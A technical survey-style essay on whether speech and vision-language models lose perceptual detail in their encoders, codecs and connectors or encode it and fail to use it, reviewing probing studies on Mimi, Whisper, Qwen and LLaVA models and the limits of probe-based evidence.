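Merging 201 energies into 80 bands leaves at least 121 independent ways one window's energies can vary without changing the bands. Nearly all of these variations are above 1,000 hertz. Below that, the bands are about 37 hertz apart, as fine as the Fourier transform itself. Near 8,000 hertz they are about 300 hertz apart, so the merging blurs the hiss of an "s" much more than the intonation of a sentence. Whisper also raises anything more than 80 decibels below the loudest point to that level, so a very faint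 background noise can disappear from a recording that contains a bang.

None of this fixed processing removes speaking style. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of four speakers saying the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, laughing and whispering. They trained linear probes on three speakers and tested them on the fourth. In the encoder of Whisper-large-v2, accuracy rose from about 50% at the first layer to 83% near the end, where chance is 14%. The encoder computes everything from the spectrogram, so by the data-processing inequality the spectrogram must also contain information about style, and the fixed processing cannot explain why a model built on this encoder would miss a whisper.

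### How a neural codec works

A codec compresses sound and rebuilds it. Engineers designed the rules of older codecs by hand, while a neural codec learns its rules from recordings. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of a neural codec. An encoder turns the sound into one vector per short frame. A quantiser replaces each vector with code numbers, often by residual vector quantisation (RVQ), in which each codebook after the first encodes the error left by the one before. A decoder then rebuilds the sound from the codes. Training adjusts all three parts so that the output resembles the original, usually with a second network trained to distinguish real recordings from rebuilt ones.

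Mimi is the codec of Moshi, a conversational model from the French laboratory Kyutai. It takes sound at 24,000 samples a second and produces 12.5 frames a second, each with eight codes from codebooks of 2,048 entries. One code carries at most 11 bits, so the bit budget is

8 × 11 = 88 bits per frame

88 × 12.5 = 1,100 bits per second

At 16 bits per sample, the original sound uses 384,000 bits per second, about 350 times Mimi's 1,100. Mimi's codes cannot reproduce every detail of the sound wave, but they could still carry tone of voice. A two-second sentence is encoded in 25 frames totalling 2,200 bits, and identifying one of seven speaking styles takes fewer than three bits.

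Mousavi and colleagues encoded audiobook recordings with Mimi, using eight codebooks, and then decoded them. A speech recogniser got 2.8% of the words wrong in the original recordings and 3.7% in the decoded ones. Voice similarity, scored so that 1 is a perfect match, was 0.70 with eight codebooks and 0.85 with 32. The smaller bit budget of eight codebooks therefore affected the speaker's voice more than the words.

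Each Mimi frame lasts 80 milliseconds, about as long as an average speech sound, so one frame often covers parts of several sounds. A probe that assigns one sound to each frame will have some misleading labels, however good the codes are.

### Speech units

Speech units are another kind of discrete code. They come from models such as HuBERT and WavLM, which learn from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden stretches of speech. K-means clustering sorts a model's activations into groups, and the pipeline replaces each activation with the number of the nearest group. With 500 groups and 50 frames a second, the units carry at most about 450 bits per second.

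Many pipelines also delete repeated units to shorten the sequence, which can turn different sounds into the same input. For example, if every frame of a vowel gets the same unit, a short "so" and a drawn-out "sooo" become identical, and no later layer can recover how long the speaker held the vowel.

Codec tokens have to preserve the voice and the background noise because the decoder rebuilds the sound from them. Speech units don't have to preserve either, and studies disagree about how much of the voice they keep. *Universal Speech Token Learning via Low-Bitrate Neural Codec and Pretrained Representations* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) states that units from clustering mainly encode the words and often lose the speaker's manner. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Onda, Fukayama and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that disagree on whether units retain prosody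 (the pitch, loudness and timing of speech), as well as evidence that speaker identity remains readable.

A single unit per frame can also lose phonetic detail. *Bridging the Gap between Continuous and Informative Discrete Representations* (Li, Li et al., 2025) used product quantisation to give each frame several units, which reduced transcription errors by roughly a fifth compared with ordinary k-means. The single unit had therefore left out information that a recogniser could use.

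### Discrete and continuous inputs compared

Mousavi and colleagues compared the two kinds of code by training small networks on each to perform the same tasks. For the continuous baseline, they used WavLM's activations without clustering. EnCodec and DAC are codecs trained only to rebuild sound, whereas Mimi's training also pushes its first codebook towards WavLM's activations. These are some of the results:

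| Input | Codebooks | Word errors | Emotion correct | Speaker correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM, continuous | – | 4.1% | 63.1% | 99.7% |
| WavLM units | 2 | 4.8% | 61.5% | 76.6% |
| WavLM units | 6 | 5.1% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| EnCodec | 8 | 8.4% | 44.7% | 94.3% |
| DAC | 2 | 14.8% | 45.2% | 97.9% |
| Mimi | 8 | 9.7% | 51.1% | 79.5% |
| Mimi | 32 | 10.8% | 46.8% | 63.9% |

The three WavLM rows give the fairest comparison because they start from the same kind of model. Clustering had little effect on emotion but a large effect on speaker identity, and using more codebooks recovered much of the loss. On emotion, the units with six codebooks matched the continuous features, although Mousavi and colleagues write that continuous features consistently do better.

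EnCodec and DAC had far lower emotion scores than the WavLM units, although they are usually said to preserve the manner of speaking. This is probably because their codes contain the emotion in a form that a small network cannot easily extract.

Mimi scored worse on all three tasks with 32 codebooks than with eight, even though the first eight codes are the same in both versions and a decoder could ignore the rest. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that extra codebooks make the input more complex to model and that the later ones often add redundant detail. The speaker score with 32 codebooks also varied a lot between training runs. The table therefore measures what one kind of decoder learned to use, and the input ceiling could be much higher.

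### Speech sounds in Mimi's codebooks

Mimi's developers describe its first codebook as "semantic" and the other seven as "acoustic". In this field, "semantic" usually means that the codes reflect speech sounds, not the meanings of words. Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, tested the division by measuring how well each codebook predicts phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words. They used 58 recordings of one sentence and 55 of another, each by a different speaker. They labelled each frame with the phoneme that fills most of it and computed

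PNMI = I(code; phoneme) / H(phoneme)

The result is 1 if the code determines the phoneme and 0 if it gives no information about it. The first codebook scored 0.84 on both sentences. The second scored 0.62 and 0.56, and the other six scored between 0.62 and 0.67. Saloev and colleagues conclude that all eight codebooks carry phonetic information.

The scores for the later codebooks are hard to interpret because small samples inflate this measure. The recordings of the first sentence contain only 2,436 frames. If every frame had a different code, each code would occur with only one phoneme and the score would be 1, even if the codes were random. When Saloev and colleagues shuffled the first codebook's codes, they still got scores of 0.22 and 0.29. They report no baseline for the other codebooks, where it is probably higher. In *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, Ballier, Saloev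 and colleagues (2026) encoded many variants of a single sentence and found 27 different codes for the altered syllable in the first codebook but 823 in the eighth.

Ballier and colleagues provide better evidence for the same conclusion. They predicted the phoneme in each frame from the most similar other frames, a method that does not favour rare codes. Accuracy was 68.3% with all eight codes and lower with the first code alone.

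Two experiments that replaced the first codebook's codes suggest that the other seven codebooks carry a good deal of the information about the words. Ballier and colleagues filled the first codebook with arbitrary numbers and found that the rebuilt speech sounded much the same. But when Saloev and colleagues replaced all its codes with one constant, a speech recogniser's word error rate rose to 70%, from 19% on the original speech and 49% on speech passed through Mimi with its codes unchanged. The rise from 19% to 49% is far greater than the loss Mousavi and colleagues measured. Saloev and colleagues tested eight sentences from one speaker, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

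The codes also do not match phonemes one to one. In the first codebook, a phoneme typically had about six different codes within one sentence. For 14 of the 15 phonemes that occurred in both sentences, the mix of codes differed significantly between the two, and some phonemes shared almost no codes across them. A researcher who looks for one code per phoneme would find none and might wrongly conclude that Mimi discards phonemes. A decoder trained on one sentence could also fail on another, so it needs training speech with many different contexts.

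### Pitch and emphasis

Ballier and colleagues also tested whether Mimi's codes preserve prosody. They used software to make 1,029 versions of the sentence "He arrived on time", varying the pitch, length and pitch glide of the last syllable. They then predicted each version's settings from the five other versions whose codes for that syllable were most similar. The predictions were right 92.3% of the time for length, 15.5% for pitch and 8.1% for the glide.

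The pitch score is weak evidence that Mimi discards most of the melody of speech, because the test was very strict. Pitch ranged from 100 to 490 hertz in steps of 10, which gave 40 possible answers, so guessing would be right about 2.5% of the time. An answer of 310 hertz counted as wrong if the true pitch was 300, although the difference is only about half a semitone. The method also checked only whether codes were identical, so two different codes for nearly the same sound counted as no more alike than any other two different codes.

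The 92.3% for length is also less impressive than it looks because, as Ballier and colleagues note, a longer syllable produces more frames, which makes length easy to detect. A better test of pitch would be to rebuild the sound from the codes with Mimi's decoder and measure its pitch. If the rebuilt versions differ in pitch as the originals did, the codes contain pitch information.

Onda and colleagues tested speech units more directly by raising the pitch or loudness of recorded speech, converting the original and altered versions into units, and counting how many units changed. They compared four self-supervised models. In those that learn by predicting hidden frames, more units changed when a single word was emphasised than when the whole sentence was, particularly for loudness. A probe for emphasis might therefore succeed on units where a probe for overall volume fails.

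Training the clustering on emotional speech instead of neutral reading made the units more sensitive to prosody, although the underlying activations were the same. Some of the units' insensitivity to prosody must therefore come from the clustering step. However, a change in units within a minimal pair does not prove that a decoder could tell a higher pitch from a louder voice.

What a tokeniser preserves also depends on its designers' aims. *Phonological Tokenizer* (2026) describes units trained to keep prosody while dropping the speaker's identity. Of the tokenisers compared, these units did best at emotion recognition and, as intended, poorly at speaker identification. If a probe failed to identify the speaker in a model that receives these units, that would not be surprising.

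### Which models receive codes

Moshi receives Mimi's codes, and Ballier and colleagues list the conversational agent Sesame and the speech translator Hibiki as other users of the codec. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a model that quantises the output of a Whisper encoder. Its quantiser is trained partly on how well a small language model can perform audio tasks with the codes, which encourages it to keep the information those tasks require. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) uses a single codebook and trains its encoder only to recognise words. That training does not reward preserving tone of voice, though Whisper's encoder, also trained to transcribe, does preserve it.

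Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal and Audio Flamingo 3 receive continuous features from an encoder, while HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni receives both continuous features and discrete tokens. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no separate speech encoder and takes in sound as continuous tokens that each cover 40 milliseconds. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) notes that even tokens this short blur the labels for individual speech sounds.

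### Does the model lack the tone of voice or ignore it?

Finding out why models miss tone of voice requires testing both the audio path and the language model. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested both in four models that take continuous features. They used recordings in which the same speaker says the same or nearly the same words both as a question and as a statement, or with different emotions, so the models could not infer the answer from the words.

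They first trained linear probes on the audio encoder and on the features it passes to the language model. They then applied the language model's output layer to its intermediate activations, to see which answer the model already favoured. Finally, they asked the model for the answer and compared its score with two others, one from a transcript alone and one from a transcript that states the tone in words. The share of the gap that the sound recovers is

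(score with sound − score with transcript) / (score with stated tone − score with transcript)

These are the shares:

| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D recordings | Emotion, VESUS recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | – | 59% |

(DeSTA2.5 has no score on CREMA-D because it trained on those recordings.)

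In the three models with Whisper-style encoders, the features that reached the language model still contained information about both emotion and intonation. Phi-4's encoder, by contrast, barely represented emotion at any layer on VESUS. On CREMA-D, emotion was readable halfway through Phi-4's encoder but faded before reaching the language model, so the loss occurred inside the model's own audio layers.

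DeSTA2.5 is the clearest case of a model that does not use information present in its activations. It labelled every recording a statement, although its late activations separated questions from statements perfectly. This can happen because the model answers "question" only when the score for "question" is higher than the score for "statement". If the first score minus the second is −1 for every question and −3 for every statement, the two groups are perfectly separated, but the model always answers "statement".

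Peng and Nuchged classify seven of the eleven combinations of model and dataset as cases of underuse. The evidence is strongest for emotion. For questions and statements, linear probes found only 0.23 to 0.41 bits out of a possible one bit in three of the models. The interval for the fourth, Audio Flamingo 3, includes zero, so its activations may contain little information about intonation for the model to underuse.

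They also changed the activations to see whether the model's answers would change. For each pair of tones of voice, they subtracted the average activation for one tone from the average for the other, then added a multiple of the difference to a late layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this raised the share of angry recordings that the model labelled as angry from 37% to 100%. But the model also began to label some neutral recordings as angry, so the change had pushed it towards that answer rather than restoring its ability to tell the tones apart. The experiment shows that the direction given by this difference can control the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

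Koduru and colleagues found a similar gap with their seven speaking styles. Probes on the audio encoders of Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma, a model that can clone voices, identified the style with 82% to 85% accuracy. When the researchers asked the models to describe the tone, the answers matched the style in 20% of cases for Qwen2-Audio, 54% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 23% for Chroma. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including laughter.

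Part of this gap is an artefact of the scoring. The probes were trained on examples of the seven labels, while the models had to answer in their own words. Qwen2.5-Omni often called sad speech "sleepy", which counted as an error although the answer reflected the low energy of the speech. Vocabulary does not explain the whole gap, because Qwen2-Audio recognised only 1.2% of whispers even though the prompt included "whispering" as a possible answer. Probes for style remained at 78% to 80% accuracy throughout its language model.

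Chroma shows how a negative result in one layer can mislead. Probe accuracy for style fell from 85% in the audio encoder to about 57% at the start of its speech-generating network, then rose to 80% twelve layers later. A more powerful probe at the low point did no better than the linear one. Unless style information entered by another route, it must have been present there in a form that neither probe could detect. Both probes used activations averaged over the whole recording, which may have hidden it.

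Koduru and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Chroma's language model never receives the style. They base this on a similarity measure that gave nearly the same values for every style, and they did not probe the language model's layers. A high similarity score is weak evidence that the style is absent, because the same measure was above 0.9 throughout Whisper's encoder, where probes could identify the style 83% of the time.

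The training task may explain why some models use tone more than others. Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni have nearly identical encoders, but only Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to produce speech, which requires choosing a tone. Koduru and colleagues consider this the main cause of its better answers. The two models also have different connectors, so the comparison does not isolate the training task. Probing only the layers near the end of a model could also understate its information about the speaker and manner of speech. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found that this information was most prominent in the first seven layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio.

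Discrete codes make it more plausible that the input lacks emotional tone, but the evidence is less direct. Mousavi and colleagues trained language models with 357 million parameters on the codes of different tokenisers. In 71.5% of cases, the model trained on Mimi's codes preferred a recording with a consistent emotional tone to one in which the tone changed. Guessing would give 50%, so some trace of the tone must have survived in the codes. The same model scored 52% when the task was to prefer a tone that suited the words, and no tokeniser gave more than 53%. The model may not have learned to connect tone with meaning, or the codes may contain enough information to detect a change in tone but not to identify the tone.

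*ProsodyLM* (2025) reports that language models trained on conventional speech tokens showed no obvious ability to handle prosody. A model trained instead on a transcript followed by tokens for each word's prosody learned to recognise emotion and stress. The new format preserves more of the prosody and also presents it in a form closer to text, so the result does not show whether the conventional tokens had lost too much prosody or had encoded it in a form that was hard for the model to learn from.

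Audio codes that look like text can carry information about emotion. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) studied a connector that represents sound using selected entries from a text vocabulary. A linear probe given only each entry's frequency identified the emotion 63.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for averaged Whisper activations. Almost none of the selected entries named an emotion, so searching them for words such as "sad" would not have revealed this information.

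To settle this for Moshi, a researcher could record people saying the same sentences as questions and as statements, then train a strong decoder on Mimi's codes. The decoder should take the codes in order, because intonation is a pattern across several frames, and the test recordings should come from new speakers. The researcher would then probe Moshi's activations on those recordings and check whether it answers the questions as questions. If the decoder succeeds and the probe fails, either Moshi loses the intonation or the probe is too weak to detect it. If both succeed and the replies are still wrong, Moshi encodes the intonation but does not use it.

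## Finding where a vision-language model loses or ignores detail

Peng and Nuchged located failures with tone of voice by probing several points along the path from sound to answer. The same method works for images. In a typical vision-language model, a researcher can try to read a property from the vision encoder's output, the connector's output, the language model's layers and the final answer. If the footnote digit is readable from the encoder's features but not after the connector, the connector is the most likely place it was lost. If the digit is readable up to the last layer and the answer is still wrong, the model retains the digit but does not use it.

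### Reading one property at several points

Zhaoning Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, applied this method to questions about pairs of images. The first image has one marked location, and the second has four candidates labelled A to D, one of which matches it. The encoder processes each image separately, so only the language model can compare them. In one task, the second image contains exact copies of meaningless squiggles from the first, in new positions. In the other, the model has to match points on two different objects of the same kind, such as the left ears of two cats. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing gives 25%:

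| Where the match was read | Copied squiggles | Points on different objects |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens at the marked locations | 100% | about 60% |
| Probe on the activation that produces the answer | 64% | 43% |
| Answer after calibration | 43% | 46% |
| Answer | 41% | 44% |

Calibration means fitting a small classifier to the model's scores for the four letters. This corrects for a bias towards one letter, as when DeSTA2.5 labels every recording a statement.

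The model fails in a different place on each task. With squiggles, the probe on the final position beats the calibrated answer by 21 points, so the result of the comparison reaches that position but does not determine the output. With points on different objects, that gap disappears, and accuracy drops earlier, between the image tokens and the final position. The 100% in the first row is less informative than it looks, because the copies are identical pixel for pixel and the readout was given their locations.

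Zhang then tested whether the model uses the signal the probe found. Removing the probe's directions from the activation, or amplifying them by a factor of up to four, changed accuracy on the squiggles by at most 0.2 points. The output therefore does not depend on the signal in the form the probe detects at that layer.

A repair experiment gives better evidence that the image tokens contained unused information. Training only a few attention heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy on the different objects by 25 to 28 points. Qwen3-VL-8B reached about 70%, compared with the 60% that the readout had recovered from its image tokens. The readout had therefore underestimated what those tokens contained, even though it used the right locations.

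Whether a probe finds a property can also depend on which token position it reads. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on simple diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows. When asked which way the arrow between A and B pointed, the model was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on single image patches also did poorly on this property. Probe accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that name the two nodes, where the language model gathers information from several patches. Probe scores just before and just after the connector were nearly identical for all the properties they tested, so the connector was not the cause of the poor results.

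Yoshida and colleagues' first probes learned a shortcut. A probe for the colour of node A could score almost perfectly on some patches by outputting whatever colour the patch contained, regardless of which node it belonged to. The researchers removed the shortcut by adding diagrams with no node A, which the probe had to label as such.

Their scores for image patches are also biased upward, because for each layer they report the accuracy of the best patch, chosen on the test images. With 200 test diagrams and two labels, a probe that guessed at random on several hundred patches could reach nearly 60% on the best one. Scores slightly above 50% are therefore weak evidence that a patch contains the arrow's direction. Choosing the patch on one set of diagrams and testing it on another would remove this bias.

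### What changed neighbours reveal about the connector

The connector is a natural suspect because it often reduces the number of tokens. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured how much it rearranges the encoder's features. For each image in a collection, they found the k most similar images before and after the connector and computed

overlap = (images that are among the k nearest both times) / k

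In LLaVA and Idefics2, connectors changed roughly 40% to 60% of the neighbours. In Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% changed.

A connector can change an image's nearest neighbour without losing information. Suppose three images have the features A = (0, 0), B = (2, 0) and C = (0, 1). The nearest neighbour of A is C. If the connector multiplies the second number by three, C moves to (0, 3) and B becomes the nearest neighbour. Dividing the second number by three restores the original features exactly.

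The Qwen2.5-VL result illustrates the same point in a real model. Li and colleagues searched a collection of bird photographs for images of the same species and measured how often the first five results included a match. The connector lowered this rate from 21.8% to 17.2% in LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% in Idefics2. In Qwen2.5-VL, whose connector changed the most nearest neighbours, the rate rose from 11.7% to 26.4%. A connector cannot add information about the bird, so Qwen2.5-VL's must have made the species easier to find by simple similarity.

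High overlap would not rule out a loss either. A footnote digit affects the overall similarity of two pages so little that a connector could delete it without changing any page's neighbours.

Their other test looks for loss more directly. For each model, they trained a second network f to reconstruct the encoder's features from the connector's output, and measured the squared error for every patch:

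error = ‖v − f(c)‖²

where v is the encoder's feature vector for the patch and c is the connector's output for the whole image. A low error would show that the connector had preserved most of what varies in the features. On a standard set of photographs, the average error was 0.09 for LLaVA, 0.80 for Idefics2 and 1.07 for Qwen2.5-VL.

Qwen2.5-VL's reconstruction error was twelve times LLaVA's, but this doesn't show that its connector loses twelve times as much, because the reconstruction networks also differed. LLaVA's connector keeps one token per patch, so a simple three-layer network could reverse it. The other two connectors merge patches and needed a transformer. When Li and colleagues used a transformer for LLaVA, the error on one dataset rose from 0.05 to 0.24, although the connector was the same. They also rescaled the features with their mean and standard deviation. If the reported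 errors are averages over the rescaled entries, a network that ignored its input and always predicted the mean would score about 1. Qwen2.5-VL's error would then mean that its reconstruction network had learned almost nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate loss in the connector from the limits of the reconstruction network.

Comparing the sizes of a connector's input and output gives a rough idea of whether it could lose detail. LLaVA's connector turns 576 vectors of 1,024 entries into 576 vectors of 4,096, so its output is large enough to preserve everything. Idefics2's turns 576 vectors of 1,152 entries into 64 vectors of 4,096, which cuts the total number of entries by about 60%. In exact arithmetic, some different combinations of features must therefore produce the same output, but real images may not produce those combinations, and the lost detail may not include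 anything a user would ask about.

The patch errors are somewhat related to the models' mistakes. On questions from blind and partially sighted people about their own photographs, LLaVA and Idefics2 were less accurate when the error was high in the region that contained the answer. In one case, LLaVA gave the fifth number in a picture as "18" when it was 8, and patches over the 8 were among the ten worst reconstructed. Such cases suggest where detail may have been lost. A decoder trained to read digits from the connector's output could test this, but its failure would indicate a loss only if the same kind of decoder could read the digits from the encoder's output.

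### Why a falling probe score does not measure lost information

Another apparent case of loss comes from inside the language model. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, examined value vectors, which contain what one token passes to others through attention. The image comes before the question in the input, so its value vectors do not depend on the question. They tested these vectors in LLaVA-OneVision on six tasks and compared them with the connector's output and with the original SigLIP, the vision encoder from which the model's own encoder was trained further. Each task has its own measure, and higher is better:

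| Task | Connector output | Best value vectors | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating an object from the background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Outlining an object shared by several images | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Outlining a named kind of object | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outlining an object from a description | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching points between images | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Following an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

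SigLIP outperforms the connector's output on all six tasks and outperforms the best value vectors on the first three. Liu and colleagues conclude that training the encoder as part of the larger model reduced the visual information the encoder provides.

However, further training changed SigLIP's weights, so the original encoder and this model's encoder process the image differently. Neither encoder takes the other's output as input, so the data-processing inequality does not relate their outputs. The comparison may well show that joint training made some properties harder to read, but it does not locate a step at which the model deleted them.

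The table also contains evidence that its scores don't measure how much information is present. The language model computes its value vectors for the image from the connector's output, yet the value vectors score higher than that output on every task. By the data-processing inequality, they can't contain any information about the image that the output lacks. On the point-matching task, a good decoder could therefore have scored at least nine points above the 36.9 measured for the connector's output.

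Within the language model, scores for the outlining tasks peak around layers 14 and 15, then drop steeply. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the later layers shift to producing text. But each value vector comes from one attention head and carries only part of the information about a token, so a drop could also mean that the information has spread over several heads or taken a form the test cannot detect.

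Zhaoning Zhang warns that differences in probe accuracy between layers do not measure how much information was lost. Probes measure usable information, which can fall and rise again. If a linear probe scores 80% at layer 14 and 60% at layer 20, it would be wrong to report that the model lost the property in a quarter of cases.

An experiment on LLaVA shows that a property can be hard to read at one stage and easy to read later. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) tests how well parts of animals and people can be identified from the patches that show them. A patch of fur is hard to recognise as a tail without the rest of the cat, so the experiment blocked those patches from exchanging information with the rest of the image. The parts became much harder to identify when this exchange was blocked in both the encoder and the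 language model. When it was blocked only in the encoder, the language model largely made up for the missing context in its own layers. A probe on the tail's patch at the encoder's output would have done badly, although the encoder's other patches still contained the context needed to recognise it.

By the data-processing inequality, decoding a detail at one point in the model is evidence that the detail was present at every earlier point the image had to pass through. Suppose a decoder reads a digit in the image correctly 90% of the time at layer 20, but a probe at layer 10 scores only 50%. If layer 20 receives the image only through layer 10, the lower score reflects a limit of the probe or the position it reads. To argue that a layer lost the digit, a researcher needs a strong decoder that succeeds just before the layer and fails just after it, and no success at any later point.

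### Grids that the encoder captures and the model cannot copy

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared encoder features with complete answers on a task where every detail counts. The model sees a 512 by 512 pixel image of a grid of coloured squares and has to write the matching table of numbers, for example 0 for white, 1 for red and 2 for blue. The colours are random, so the model can't guess a square's colour from its neighbours.

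InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B did not copy a single 9 by 9 grid without error. On 12 by 12 grids with three colours, each got about 35% of the squares right, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Commercial models did better but failed on somewhat larger grids. GPT-5.2, for example, copied 94.3% of the 12 by 12 grids perfectly but none of the 20 by 20 grids.

Probes on the open models' vision encoders did far better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict each square's colour from the features at its location, taken just before the connector. On 32 by 32 grids, where each square fills exactly one patch, the probes got every square right in both models. On 64 by 64 grids, with four squares to a patch, they still got 69.3% right for InternVL and 54.8% for Qwen.

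This is convincing evidence that the encoders preserve the grid, because the colours are random and the probe cannot infer them from context. It rules out the resizing, the patches and the encoder as causes of the failure on 12 by 12 grids. The connector could still be a cause, because nobody probed its output. Qwen's connector merges each two by two block of patches into a token that covers 32 pixels a side. The squares in a 12 by 12 grid are about 43 pixels wide, so merging alone need not destroy the colours.

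Part of the failure seems to arise while the model writes its answer. The probe was trained on 8,000 labelled grids and given the correct location of each square. The full model had no such training and had to track its position in the grid while writing 144 numbers. In both open models, accuracy generally declined towards the right and bottom of the grid, which suggests that they lost track of position as the output grew.

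The effect of adding colours supports this explanation. More colours made the squares harder to read from the encoder. On 48 by 48 grids, the accuracy of Qwen's probe fell from 72.3% with three colours to 54.4% with ten. But on 6 by 6 grids, the full model's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 82.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more varied grid has more landmarks and fewer repetitive stretches. Asking the model for the colour of one square at a time would help to show whether it misreads colours or loses its place.

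Their results also complicate the claim that joint training harms the encoder. On 32 by 32 grids, probes read 75.4% of the squares from the original version of Qwen's encoder and 100% from the version trained jointly with the full model. Joint training may therefore make some details easier to read and others harder. The jointly trained version also handles position differently, so training may not explain the whole improvement.

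### Answers that do not change with the image

Another way to look for unused detail is to damage the relevant part of an image and see whether the output changes. Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the region that each question asks about in six models and compared the probabilities of the next token before and after:

sensitivity = KL(p ‖ p_blurred)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. It was below 0.05 in 40% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and question set, meaning that the blur hardly affected the output in those cases.

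Zhang then took 83 images with low sensitivity in Qwen3-VL-8B and trained linear probes to distinguish the blurred versions from the clean ones. Probes on the models' own vision encoders were right 72% to 79% of the time, but blurring changed the models' most likely answer in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang reports a gap between the two figures of 66 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model.

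The gap is smaller than it appears, because guessing whether an image is blurred is right 50% of the time. An encoder with no trace of the blur and a model that never changed its answer would therefore produce a gap of 0.5. Zhang also selected the images for Qwen3-VL-8B's low rate of change, so the sample guarantees a low rate for that model. The rates of 6% to 11% in the other five models are more informative.

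The probe also detects blur, not whether the answer is correct. If a spoon is still recognisable after a picture is blurred, the model should give the same answer when asked whether the picture contains one. Many of the answers that were insensitive to blurring were correct. On questions about whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong in only 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of cases. On another set of questions, it made fewer errors in the least sensitive fifth than in the most sensitive fifth.

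The study identifies some real failures, such as cases where three models answered with over 99% confidence that visible objects were absent, whether or not the region was blurred. A researcher could measure how common these failures are by using pairs of images that differ only in a detail that changes the correct answer, such as whether a footnote contains a 3 or an 8. If the digit can be identified from the encoder's features but the model gives the same answer for both images, the model has failed to use the digit.

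Liu and colleagues came closer to this by comparing a model's answers with answers taken directly from its value vectors. In one test, the model had to choose which of two pictures shared the style of a third. The value-vector method chose the picture whose average vector was more similar to the third picture's. In 33.3% of cases this method was right and the model was wrong, and in 6.0% the model was right and the method was wrong.

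The model got 46.2% of the questions wrong, and the value vectors gave the right answer to 72% of those, or 33.3% of all questions. Some of these right answers must be luck, because guessing between two pictures is right half the time. If the value vectors contained the answer for a share k of the questions the model got wrong, and the choice was random for the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.72, so k is about 0.44. On that assumption, the model did not use available information on about 20% of all questions, which is still a large loss of accuracy for a model that answered only 53.8% correctly.

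### How many errors come from unused evidence

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to estimate this share while allowing for probe errors. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph from a list. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to check whether its image tokens contained evidence for the right answer.

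The probe applies the language model's output layer to the tokens that cover the object, which ranks every vocabulary word by how strongly each token supports it. For a yellow car, it measures how many other colours rank below "yellow" at each layer, and a logistic regression turns these scores into a decision. A second probe checks whether the model has located the car. Both probes succeeded in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

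These figures would be the shares of errors with unused evidence if the probe never made mistakes. To allow for mistakes, let u be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, and D the share in which the probe detects it. Let a be the chance that the probe detects evidence that is present, and b the chance that it correctly reports nothing when the evidence is absent. The errors in which the probe reports nothing come from two sources:

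1 − D = u(1 − a) + (1 − u)b

The first term cannot be negative, so 1 − D ≥ (1 − u)b. Rearranging gives a lower bound:

u ≥ 1 − (1 − D)/b

Nobody can measure b directly, because that would require knowing which errors lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues therefore added moderate noise to the object in each wrongly answered picture and recorded how often the probe then reported nothing. They assume that b is at least this high. Their published bounds imply rates of about 0.69 for LLaVA and 0.77 for Qwen:

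LLaVA: 1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775

Qwen: 1 − 0.300/0.769 = 0.610

The upper bound follows in the same way. The errors in which the probe detects evidence satisfy

D = ua + (1 − u)(1 − b)

so D ≥ ua and u ≤ D/a. To estimate a, they blurred everything except the object, which should make the evidence clearer, and assumed that a is at least the detection rate on those pictures. In LLaVA's test, this raised detection only from 86.5% to 88.8%, which gives an upper bound of about 97% and so excludes very little.

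The lower bound matters more, and it depends heavily on b. Keeping the probe's detection rates fixed and changing only b gives:

| Chance that the probe reports nothing when evidence is absent | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed (0.69 and 0.77) | 77.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 0% |

One reasonable argument for the assumption is that the noise was mild enough to leave the object recognisable, so much of the evidence should remain. The probe should more often report nothing when the evidence is completely absent. When the researchers increased the noise until it nearly destroyed the object, the probe reported nothing in 89.6% of LLaVA's errors.

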